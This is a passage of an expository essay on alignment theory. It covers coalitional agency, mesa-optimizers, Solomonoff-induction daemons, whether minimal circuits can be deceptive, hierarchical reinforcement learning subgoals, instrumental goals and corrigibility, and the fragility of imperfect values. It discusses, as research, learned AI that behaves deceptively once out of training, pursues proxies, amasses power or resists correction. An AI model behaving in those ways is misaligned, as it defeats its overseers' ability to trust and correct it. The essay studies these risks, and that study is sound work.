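Petersen then considered whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. He imagined a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. He also proved that when an agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead and chance plays no part, its preferences become no more complete if no new options appear. If new ones do appear under the same conditions,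 there is a permanent limit on how far the gaps can close, and some always remain.

This answers the charge that gaps must lead to waste, but Petersen's agent is a single chooser that sticks to its plans. In a committee whose members really have their own interests, the member who loses the coin toss can then veto the offer to avoid a loss of 1, so the deal is worthless unless something prevents the veto.

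Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests. These subagents bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole set simpler. Outside incentives affect their bargaining positions but don't determine the result. A goal that gained influence early may keep some of it after other subagents have become much cleverer, as a childhood ambition can still influence an adult.

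Nobody outside the agent enforces these bargains, and a later self may lose a great deal by keeping an old promise, especially if the earlier self made it by mistake. Ngo offers a tentative answer, without claiming to have established it. If an agent breaks its past self's commitments, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Agents that can trust themselves over time have much to gain, so many might settle on keeping their word.

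Sometimes a promise can't be kept in its original form. A medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul to heaven may later conclude that souls and heaven don't exist. He could drop the goal or replace it with something like avoiding torture while alive, but keeping it unchanged would mean reasoning about an imaginary world. A coalition that had promised to serve such a goal would have to decide what counts as keeping the promise once the goal no longer makes sense.

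The theory is still at an early stage. *Hierarchical Agency* calls the lack of good mathematics for agents made of agents a critical gap in AI alignment. Ngo now supervises research on these questions. One project listed on Ngo's page for the MATS mentoring programme treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared interests. Another project from the group, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, draws analogies between markets and the algorithms that train learning systems.

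### A standard outside the agent

If the chess program that took the queen has only the goals its parts pursue, then its goal was to gain material, and it achieved that goal. But it lost the game, and its programmer would still have wanted to fix it. An agent can depart from its designer's or user's goal however it is organized internally.

Ngo expects capable AI systems to start with a mixture of values, some that people approve of, like honesty, and some that people reward by mistake, like appearing trustworthy without being so. At first their behaviour would probably be acceptable, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of these values. But he worries that a system that values curiosity, new tools and stockpiling resources might later combine them into a single aim of gaining power over the world. Its values would then be more unified, but the ones that had kept it in check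 would have lost their influence. For this reason Ngo distrusts arguments that use shards to conclude that the risk from AI is very low.

The coalition picture also provides some replies. Goals with enough bargaining power may resist being absorbed into a simpler one. A part that shares human aims could gain influence because it can warn people about the others, even if it never does. Ngo honours his younger self's wishes because doing so takes little of what he now has, and he hopes very capable systems will honour human wishes for the same reason, though he warns against wishful thinking here. These replies affect how likely an AI is to depart from what its users want, but they don't rule it out.

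### The three claims without a top

If an agent has no goal above its parts, the delegation claim is trivially true of it, because there is no goal to test each step of thinking against. The claim is more useful when applied to the parts themselves. The pepperoni member can veto an order, but like any resource-bounded agent it can't check all the thinking behind every proposal.

On this view, the escape claim is much weaker, at least for the agent's own goals. Keeping a mushroom pizza when pepperoni is on offer can't be a departure from a goal that doesn't rank the two. Keeping a plain pizza would be a mistake, because a change could help one member without hurting the other. Missing the gain from the coin toss would also be a mistake. If the members have made a deal, breaking it is also a kind of escape. The escape claim is just as strong as before when measured against a designer's or user's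 goal.

The claim about conflict changes most on this view. Agents normally have parts with opposing goals, so finding such parts doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. But a friendship shard can outweigh a work shard without representing it. Ngo assumes that some parts do understand their situation well enough to protect their own influence. He finds this plausible for large parts, such as a whole worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones.

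## Whether the cheapest computation has a goal of its own

Taylor expected efficient agents to contain reasoners with their own goals, because running such a reasoner may take fewer resources than extracting its knowledge. Others expect efficiency to remove these reasoners, because some of their computation serves their own goals and isn't needed for the task. The two sides often mean different things by efficiency. A program can be efficient because it is short or because it runs quickly, and the shortest program for a task is often very slow.

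### Red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this dispute. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training a neural network is optimization in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. The training process is the base optimizer, and the standard by which it scores networks is the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it scores its own options is its mesa-objective.

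The programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Suppose they train an agent to reach doors in mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that plans routes to doors and an agent that plans routes to red things will get the same score. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second agent will still plan its route well, but to the chair instead of the door.

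A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design took place in the designer's head. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that "mesa-optimizer" means the whole trained network, not a small agent that emerged inside it. Such a network is a subprocess only when a larger system uses its results, as when a robot relies on a learned planner.

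### Short programs and fast programs

Suppose training has to find a program that solves one particular maze, where the correct route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways to turn at each. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take only 2,000. Training that favours short programs will produce the explorer, even though there is only one maze to solve, while training that favours fast programs will produce the list, because it avoids dead ends.

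Hubinger and colleagues use a maze like this to illustrate how a limit on description length favours learned search. A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours working out more of the answers during training.

Varied environments also favour search, and they give a simple model of why. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a completely different policy. It can tune the policies directly, which spreads the bits across all N situations. Or it can build in a search that contributes x bits to whichever situation comes up. If building that search uses f(x) bits of training, each situation gets

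(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice with 10 situations is x = 5, which gives each situation 102.5 bits, barely more than the 100 it would get from tuning alone. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits each, while putting everything into search gives about 32. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It doesn't account for the time a search takes to run, although they note that limited computing power limits x.

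### Predictions from another universe

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that applies the preference for short programs to every possible program. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then discards the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts with the rest. The weights don't depend on running time. No computer could carry out the method, but theorists often use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

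In *Open question*, Christiano wrote that he was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which he attributed to too much computing. Some short programs simulate universes with simple physical laws, and intelligent life could evolve in some of those universes. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions by Solomonoff induction. They could write a string of data at an easily described place in their universe, where a short program would read it out as a prediction. If they predicted that person's observations correctly for years, their program would keep its weight, and at an important moment they could switch to predictions that suited them. They resemble the aliens in Taylor's rocket model, except that nobody chose to simulate them.

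The threat depends on how long the competing programs are. A program free of manipulation might describe the physics of the real universe and then specify where the observer's camera is. That could take more bits than specifying a place the simulated beings had chosen because it was easy to specify. But nobody has calculated either length, and the beings would also have to work out whom they were trying to influence.

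*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a version that doesn't need other universes. Many short programs combine a simple objective with a powerful search, and the shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably one of them. Many of these programs would further their own objectives by being selected, so they would do well in training. Most simple objectives also differ from the one the programmer wanted. Each step is plausible but unproven.

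Penalizing running time can reverse the ranking. One common method adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length in bits. Suppose a program that simulates a universe is 600 bits long and runs for 2^400 steps, while an ordinary predictor is 900 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps. By length alone, the simulation has 2^300 times the weight of the predictor. With the time penalty, the totals are 1,000 for the simulation and 930 for the predictor, so the predictor has 2^70 times the weight of the simulation.

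Time limits also put deceptive programs at a disadvantage to programs that simply do the task, because only the deceptive ones have to keep checking whether they are still in training. This gave researchers some hope that selecting for speed would be enough to prevent daemons.

### The smallest circuit that does the job

Christiano posed the purest test of that hope when he asked whether a minimal circuit, the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates measures the total computation. A problem consists of a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs, and a circuit solves it if its average score reaches a set level. Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit couldn't be a daemon, for two reasons.

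Suppose a circuit has a million gates, and 50,000 of them compute whether predicting well would serve the circuit's own goal. They output "yes" on every input in the problem. An engineer could replace them with a fixed "yes" that can never change to "no", and the smaller circuit would solve the problem just as well. The original was therefore not the smallest circuit that solves the problem.

Christiano's other reason is that if a daemon solves the problem, some part of the daemon does the computation that solves it. An engineer could keep that part and discard the rest.

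Both arguments assume that the gates can be cleanly separated by function, but those that serve the daemon's goal might also help with the predictions. The worst case is cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it behaves as before but nobody can efficiently work out what its parts do. The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture would be to give a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit for the same problem. An efficient procedure would have to work on obfuscated daemons too, and obfuscation prevents that. This rules out most of the obvious strategies, but the conjecture only requires that a smaller circuit exist, so a proof need not give an efficient way to find one.

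Nobody could use minimal circuits as a practical safety measure anyway. Allender and Hirahara showed in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems* that, if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can make even an extremely rough estimate of the size of the smallest circuit for a function from a complete table of its values. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Christiano didn't think his question had much intrinsic importance, because almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity. He hoped that answering it would produce concepts for more important problems.

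Any theorem would also have to exclude some problems. If the task is to predict the moves of a hostile player, the smallest circuit may need to contain a model of that player. A player who could recognize the training games might play differently afterwards, and so would the model. Christiano expected to have to rule out problems with a goal-directed reasoner built into them. Ruling these out might exclude one of his own examples, finding the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour.

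Hubinger and colleagues proposed a related conjecture, which they called speculative, that a mesa-optimizer can't be the smallest or the shallowest circuit for a problem. The shallowest circuit is the one with the fewest gates on its longest path from input to output.

### One task made from many

Hubinger then argued that minimal circuits can be deceptive after all. By deceptive behaviour he meant a policy that generalizes badly in a way that produces a malign failure, whatever its internal reasoning. The argument has five steps:

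1. Take a family of tasks, such as "here are some labelled images, now classify this new one". Assume that the smallest circuit to reach an average score of B across the family works by learning. For each task it searches for a good policy and then runs that policy. Call this circuit L.
2. Assume that on at least one task in the family, the policy that L finds and runs is deceptive.
3. Build a single combined task. Each episode begins by drawing one task from the family at random, and then continues exactly as that task would.
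4. A circuit's score on the combined task is its average score on the N tasks in the family, (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N. So the circuits that reach B on the combined task are exactly the ones that reach B on average across the family, and the smallest of them is L.
5. The combined task includes the one on which L runs a deceptive policy. So the smallest circuit for the combined task behaves deceptively.

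L need not have a hostile goal. As Hubinger notes, it is in a sense trying to do the right thing by finding a policy that solves the problem, and on one task the easiest policy to find is deceptive. L uses as few gates as possible to find and run policies, but the policies it finds are not necessarily the smallest for their tasks.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the first two steps. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no fact about deception. If the smallest circuit for a family of tasks outputs the number 7 on one of them, the same reasoning shows that the smallest circuit for the combined task sometimes outputs 7. The proof also doesn't require L to learn, only to be the smallest circuit and to be deceptive in at least one case. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a family of one. So the argument shows that two open questions are equivalent,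 without settling either. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had made it look, and said he had included the part about learning to give a plausible story of how a smallest circuit could come to be deceptive.

Another commenter doubted the story, arguing that people train image classifiers because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly, not because learning is the fastest way to do it. The smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could find, so it could have the right policies built in. With several tasks, it could identify which one it faced and run the best policy for it. The pressure that removes reasoning about deception should also remove learning.

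Hubinger answered that built-in policies use gates too. If each policy takes a million gates and a learner takes 10^12, building in the policies takes fewer gates when there are fewer than a million tasks, and the learner takes fewer when there are more. (The learner is so large because a circuit has no loops and needs separate gates for every step of learning.) He also said he would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function faster than repeatedly stepping downhill. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would not be the best circuit if the number of possible inputs were unlimited, but still expected the best circuit to be a set of very good heuristics.

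Similar arithmetic makes it likely that some smallest circuits search. A complete table of answers for a 50-bit input would need about 10^15 entries, one for each possible value. A search that takes 50³ = 125,000 steps fits into a circuit of roughly 125,000², or 1.6 × 10^10, gates. The smallest circuit might use a cleverer method than either, and this is difficult to rule out because proving that a function has no small circuit is notoriously hard.

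The second assumption is that the learner inside a minimal circuit finds a deceptive policy, since it is harmless otherwise. Hubinger supports this by suggesting that if the real world mostly follows simple patterns, any fast learner must favour simple policies to some extent. The argument about short programs then applies to the policies it finds. His case against relying on speed therefore depends partly on the earlier, unproven case against simplicity.

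If the assumptions hold, selecting for small circuits isn't enough, because the guarantee covers the outer circuit but not what it learns. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A solution would be a criterion that makes the selected circuit use that same criterion in its own searches. In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question, but thought that something like a penalty on computation might still work. A person who understood why such a penalty is safer would put more trust in a model's forecasts if the model applied the penalty in its own internal searches, so training on that person's judgements of the forecasts would push the model to apply it. Christiano wasn't sure whether this would work in practice. Other researchers tried to design self-applying criteria in 2022, and the problem still appears to be open.

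### Goals without search

A heat-seeking missile can follow a target using a few formulas, without comparing plans, so it has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thought this definition left out too much. Demski distinguished selection, which tries many options and outputs the best, from control, which follows a single path and corrects it along the way. Thermostats and plants are controllers. A chess program does both, because it has one real game to win and searches many imagined continuations to choose each move. The distinction has no precise definition, and Demski admitted to being somewhat confused about it.

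Removing a search from a circuit doesn't necessarily change what its behaviour leads to. A circuit that stores the results of a search acts exactly as the search would have on the same inputs, and is just as harmful if those results were harmful. A conjecture that minimal circuits contain no search, even if true, would therefore not rule out harmful behaviour.

Christiano's argument about the 50,000 gates has a similar limit. It works against a downstream daemon, because the circuit can do without the daemon's reasoning from its own goal to good performance. An upstream daemon doesn't need that reasoning, since pursuing its own goal already tends to produce good performance. A commenter on Christiano's question made this point using evolution. The smallest circuit that reproduced as successfully as humans do in some range of environments would probably pursue food and friends directly, because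 working out that they help it reproduce would take extra gates. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped it reproduce. Christiano accepted the point and thought it important.

Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies of this kind as computation that training has done in advance. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children 20 years later. Caring about pain directly saves the child that calculation. They conclude that a penalty on running time makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but makes the ones that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. For example, a cleaning robot might aim to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. This can give good results, but it can also lead the robot to vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

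This is probably the best reason to expect efficiency to produce parts with different goals, since it doesn't require anything to go wrong in training. But it produces upstream daemons, which wider testing can expose, such as trying the robot in a room with plants. Demski thought a misaligned controller might do severe damage, but that a system that searches was more likely to plan betrayal explicitly.

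### What gradient descent selects for

Engineers fix the size of a network before training, which also fixes how much computing it does in one pass. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the error, rather than looking for the shortest program or the smallest circuit. In 2022 Ivan Vendrov argued that this process does not select for inner search, because the amount of computing is fixed and any used to compare options can't be used to run a better policy. Gradient descent doesn't favor brevity enough to make up for that.

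On this view, search seems natural to people because programmers' time is expensive and they prefer short programs. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, but sorting ten items this way would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) argued that critics of learned search pictured it too crudely. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour, because time is usually the tightest constraint, and then picks a store near wherever they will be. This rules out most possible trips without the person having to imagine complete trips and reject the bad ones. One general way to find such shortcuts is to solve an easier version of the problem, for example by ignoring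 every constraint except time. An agent can use this method for many goals, so training across varied tasks might well produce it.

Vendrov replied that this was a strong argument and made inner search seem substantially more likely. Wentworth's point about searches that break problems into smaller problems seemed to Vendrov to apply only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, and so not to transformers, the design behind most language models. Vendrov also still rejected the argument from short descriptions, because training usually penalises large parameter values, and a network with small values need not have a short description. Another commenter's mathematics suggested that favouring small values might be nearly equivalent to favouring short descriptions. Vendrov said that his position would depend on whether this was true, so mathematics may be able to settle the disagreement.

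The point about transformers is weaker now, because models that write out their reasoning can read it back and so continue a search far beyond a single pass through the network. Hubinger and colleagues had listed this kind of memory among the features that favour mesa-optimization, since it relaxes the limit on running time.

They also pointed out that gradient descent might never reach a mesa-optimizer that would score well, because it improves a network in small steps and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none. The same reasoning suggests that a network learns to pursue proxies before it learns to pursue the base objective. To pursue the base objective itself, a network must model how its actions affect the proxies and how the proxies affect the objective, and the second model is of little use until the first one works.

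Training can miss its objective even if the trained network does no search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the network is too small to represent the best possible function, estimation error because training uses a finite sample, and optimization error because training stops before it finds the best parameters. Suppose the best possible classifier mislabels 2% of images, the best one of the network's size 3%, the one of that size that best fits the training sample 5%, and the one training finds 6%. The shortfall is then four percentage points, one from approximation, two from estimation and one from optimization.

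In practice none of the three errors is ever zero, so Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective, however well the programmers specified it. This is good support for the escape claim, because removing the errors completely would take unlimited data and computing. They also argue that continued optimization of general-purpose systems would lead to a loss of human control. But that argument also assumes that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and resist correction whatever their goals, and the three errors don't establish this. For example, their classifier that learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them has departed from its objective, but it has no stake in whether anyone retrains it.

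## Whether subgoals stay answerable to the goal they serve

An agent can save much effort by giving a subprocess a subgoal instead of its whole goal. A taxi driver looking for the station doesn't need to know why the passenger is travelling. Taylor worried that errors would corrupt goals as they passed down a tree of subagents. But even a subgoal passed down without error can lead an agent astray, because it leaves out most of what the goal requires. Reinforcement learning research offers a way to measure that loss.

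### What a subtask can ignore

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by observing the state of its world at each step, taking an action and receiving a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. To get a robot to a place quickly, its designer can set the reward at −1 for every step, so that the shortest route has the highest total.

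Learning is slow when routes are long, because information about a distant reward has to spread back along the whole route. Hierarchical reinforcement learning shortens the routes by dividing the task. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the example of a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, which must collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of the same four places. The task has 500 states with six actions in each, so an ordinary learner has to estimate 3,000 values. Dietterich divides the task into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both parts use the same navigation subtask. Navigation doesn't depend on whether the passenger is in the taxi. It depends only on the taxi's square and its target, and it uses only the four moves, so it needs only 400 values.

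The designer defines a subtask by the actions it may use, the states in which it ends, and a value for each of those states. Dietterich calls this value a pseudo-reward because it guides learning but doesn't count towards the agent's real score.

There are then two standards for judging the result:

- A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows.
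- A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own standard (real rewards plus exit value), given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to get from one room to a goal in the next, and the first room has two doors.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
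| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The designer splits the trip into two subtasks, leaving the room and going to the goal, and gives both doors an exit value of 0. The best way to leave the room is then by the near door, which takes 3 steps instead of 5. The shortest route from there to the goal takes another 12. The policy is recursively optimal because each subtask is solved optimally by its own standard, but it is not hierarchically optimal because the robot takes 15 steps instead of 9.

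The loss has no upper limit, because the robot would use the near door even if that left 1,000 steps to go. Dietterich, who uses a similar maze, explains that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because their subtasks could end in only one state, as in a room with one door, where the robot can't choose the wrong exit.

The designer can prevent the loss by setting the exit values to −12 and −4. Leaving by the near door now scores −3 − 12 = −15 and leaving by the far door scores −5 − 4 = −9, so the robot takes the far door. The subtask still contains no description of the goal, and the exit values don't have to be exact. If none of them is wrong by more than ε, the robot loses at most 2ε, because errors count twice, as in Russell and Subramanian's bound for learned rules. In this example, errors of less than three steps wouldn't change the robot's choice.

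But the subtask is now harder to reuse. Suppose that on half the trips the goal is somewhere else, 4 steps from the near door and 12 from the far one. Those trips take 7 steps in total through the near door and 17 through the far door. A robot whose exit values depend on the goal's position will average 8 steps over both kinds of trip. If the subtask ignores the goal's position, its best policy is to always use the near door, which averages 11 steps. Averaging the exit values over the two positions doesn't help, because both doors then get −8. In return for an average of three extra steps per trip, the robot can use one policy for leaving the room whatever its destination. With 50 squares in the room and 200 possible destinations, it stores 50 choices instead of 10,000.

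Finding the right exit values also takes computation, since nobody can know that the near door leaves 12 steps without solving the rest of the problem. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed starting with guesses, finding the best policy for each subtask, using the result to correct the guesses, and repeating. They proved that this process leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. Dietterich points out that the repeated solving isn't always faster than solving the whole problem once without dividing it.

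Dietterich's experiments suggest that hierarchical learners learn faster mostly because their subtasks ignore irrelevant details. In a navigation task with 100 squares, the hierarchical learner was about three times as fast as an ordinary one when its subtasks ignored these details, and much slower when they didn't. Reconsidering its current subtask after every move shortened its routes by about one step on average, but the ordinary learner's final routes were about one step shorter still.

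That loss is small, but a careless definition of when a subtask ends can ruin the whole task. Suppose the robot can also go back through the doors, and the designer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot completes the second subtask by returning to the first room. The first subtask then sends it out again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, completing a subtask each time. In another of Dietterich's mazes, the robot could have completed a subtask for getting out of a hallway by stepping back into the intersection it had just left, and it would have learned to do so if the designer hadn't required a different intersection.

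### Getting cocoa without wrecking the kitchen

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that pursuing a subgoal, properly understood, already involves some concern for the wider plan. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, is to bake a chocolate cake. This baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But the baker has no cocoa powder, and getting some is an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means to the cake. A melted oven or a broken egg would be a problem at this stage, because the baker still has to make the cake. The instrumental goal therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other steps harder.

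The constraints are broader in a restaurant kitchen. A chef who bakes a cake to help the restaurant succeed doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, and so should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be useful. Other chefs need to find the eggs too, so the chef should put them back in the usual place or say where they are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish. A chef with the cake as a terminal goal might grab them all at the start, but one who bakes it as a means would leave them available to the others.

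Wentworth and Lorell think this closely resembles corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and doesn't obstruct the people correcting it. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, a forerunner of the argument, makes a similar comparison with tools, where a good tool solves its subproblem and does little else, unlike a screwdriver that also switches the lights on and off.

In terms of the two-door example, the baker's concern for the oven is an exit value, because returning with cocoa to a working kitchen is worth more than returning to a ruined one. Dietterich's room-leaving subtask, which gives both doors an exit value of 0, is like a shopper who doesn't care what state the kitchen is in. Wentworth and Lorell add the hope that many different goals call for the same constraints. If so, an engineer could build those constraints into a subprocess once and reuse it everywhere, which would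 avoid much of the drawback Dietterich describes. The hope seems reasonable for keeping ovens working, but it fails for the choice of door, which depends entirely on where the robot is going.

The argument fits most naturally with retargetable search, a search procedure that takes its goal as an input. The same planner can look for cocoa and then for an oven dish, and the agent can correct it by changing the input. But a planner might find cocoa faster if the agent's other planners worked on that instead of their own problems. If its planners kept taking one another over, the agent would be bad at anything that required several steps. An agent that plans well must therefore prevent this, but the argument doesn't explain how.

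Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes a related point in reply to a different worry, that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want them as a means. It argues that thinking routinely involves working out one step without spoiling later ones, so a competent agent can already do this. If that is right, an efficient agent has little reason to employ a subprocess that values money for its own sake.

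### Objections from the kitchen

Wentworth and Lorell then go much further and suggest building an AI that has no terminal goal and just avoids obstructing the subgoals that most agents have. Many of the objections concern this suggestion.

One commenter agreed that an agent will want its parts to behave like obedient limbs, but thought the important question was whether an AI would still behave that way once it was far more powerful than its human supervisors. The commenter argued that chefs in a restaurant cooperate because they all want it to succeed, and that any agents with a shared goal would do the same. The commenter expected an AI with only instrumental goals to convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots.

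One of the authors replied that this objection was about subagents, whereas the proposal was about subgoals, each an optimization problem with constraints against interfering with other subgoals. If much the same constraints appear for most terminal goals, a system can respect them without knowing which goal it is protecting. It might still build robots on a large scale, but in a way that left other plans intact and made the robots available for them.

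The commenter described two alternatives. An agent can check each action against its final goal, but this requires it to have one, and checking combinations of actions takes a lot of computation when many subgoals run in parallel. Or it can restrict every subgoal to local, reversible changes, but the commenter expected such restrictions either to fail or to leave the agent unable to do much. A corrigible agent can avoid this inaction by stopping to ask the person in charge, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent may not have anyone to ask.

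Another commenter suggested using prices instead of restrictions. An AI with too many robots to plan for jointly could put an internal price on ore, robot-hours and everything else, and let each part of its plan "buy" what it needs. The author accepted this version and said that hard constraints had only illustrated the idea. Exit values are prices of the same kind, since the −12 is the price, to the rest of the trip, of leaving by the near door. But some prices are hard to work out. The first commenter's example was damage to an AI's reputation among people who react in complicated ways, where being overcautious may take less computation than finding the right price.

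Other commenters described cases in which deference fails. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation ruins the other chefs' immediate plans but may still be serving the restaurant. The constraints on a good chef do little to protect cockroaches in the kitchen. In warfare and law enforcement, agents have reason to obstruct each other's subgoals, and an agent strong enough to overpower all others would no longer have to accommodate their subgoals. One sympathetic commenter conceded that designers would still need to specify something at the top level, though perhaps much less precisely.

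Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, groups the proposal with attempts to minimize an AI's impact, and objects that these can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, since both change what a person is trying to do. Even a plain fact can change it a lot. A similar problem arises inside a single agent. A subprocess is useful because its results change what the rest of the agent does, so a rule against interfering can't simply forbid influence.

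Most of these objections are weaker against the original claim about subgoals within one agent, because the agent's parts serve a common goal and needn't treat each other as enemies. But that claim describes what a good subgoal would contain. A designer or training process may still supply a subgoal without those constraints, as the designer of the two-door robot did.

### Slightly wrong goals and strong searches

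Any simplified subgoal will differ a little from what the agent needs, so it matters how much the agent loses as a result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which adding even a small amount of an instrumental goal to the reward leads to very poor results, as measured by the true reward.

For example, suppose a kitchen robot's true reward is 10 for baking a cake, which takes a 12-hour day, including a one-hour trip to buy cocoa. A designer who knows that cocoa is useful adds a reward of 1 for every trip. A day of baking now scores 11, but a day of 12 shopping trips scores 12, so the robot shops all day instead of baking. With a bonus of 0.9, baking would score 10.9 and shopping 10.8, so the robot would still bake and a tester would see nothing wrong.

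Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how close an agent's values must be to human values to rule out the worst outcome. They wrote about people and AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any goal and a proxy for it. People assign a value f(x) to each state of the world x, and the agent assigns g(x). Training guarantees only that g passes some test of similarity to f. The agent optimizes the world for g. At zero optimization power it changes nothing, and as its power grows without limit, the probability distribution over states concentrates where g is as high as possible. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this growth in power drives the expected value of f to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer of this kind the agent uses.

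Their first result covers a finite world in which values lie between 0 and 1 and the test limits the share of states where f and g differ. Suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only one setting, and with enough power it will cause the crash. In general, if people don't value all states equally and value none at 1, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when the test allows at least one error. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a test that tolerates errors on 0.1% of them allows one error and is too lax.

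The test can be more lenient if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic g must then be wrong about all of these as well, since an optimizer might otherwise choose one of them. If 100 of the 1,024 settings are perfect, and people distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic g can pass only if the test allows errors on 101 settings, or about 9.9%.

For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues assume that f and g have no jumps and that each reaches both 0 and 1. The test draws states at random from some probability density and limits how often f and g differ by more than a set tolerance. A catastrophic g can pass however strict the limits are. One can build it by adding a spike to f at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never samples it.

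The third result concerns an agent that values everything people value but trades these things off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet choose to serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. The frontier consists of the combinations where improving one thing means giving up some of another. If the possible combinations are bounded, some g of this kind will push human value down to a level η or below exactly when people value some point on the frontier at η or below. Such a g can drive human value to its minimum only if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape.

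These theorems show that such stand-ins exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say their spike isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural stand-ins that pass a strict test to serve people well. The results also assume unlimited optimizing power. In the first two results, g is nearly always right but badly wrong in a few places. If g were never wrong by more than ε, even an unlimited optimizer would lose at most 2ε, as with the robot whose exit values were slightly wrong.

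Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the optimization, for example with Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. In the ten-switch case, suppose the top tenth of the settings, about 102 of them, includes the one overrated setting that causes the crash. A quantilizer that picks at random from that tenth would cause the crash about 1% of the time, while a full optimizer would cause it almost every time.

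### When the goal still governs

A goal still governs a subgoal indirectly if changing the goal would change what the subprocess does, and in the right direction. The room-leaving subtask meets this condition when its exit values come from the robot's current estimate of the remaining distance, because moving the goal can then change which door the robot uses. If both exit values stay at 0, the robot uses the near door wherever the goal is, and the goal influenced only the designer's decision to have the robot leave the room.

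Current exit values are enough if they are nearly right for every ending the subprocess can bring about. If a few may be badly wrong, a stronger search is more dangerous. Suppose a subtask can end in 1,000 ways and the value of one ending is far too high. A search that examines ten endings at random will find that ending 1% of the time, while a search that examines them all will always choose it. So a more powerful subprocess needs a more accurate subgoal or fewer options. For example, the taxi's navigation subtask can't drop a passenger off in the wrong place, however wrong its exit values are, because dropping passengers off isn't one of its actions. Reconsidering the subtask after every step also helps, but it brings back some of the computation the subgoal was meant to save.

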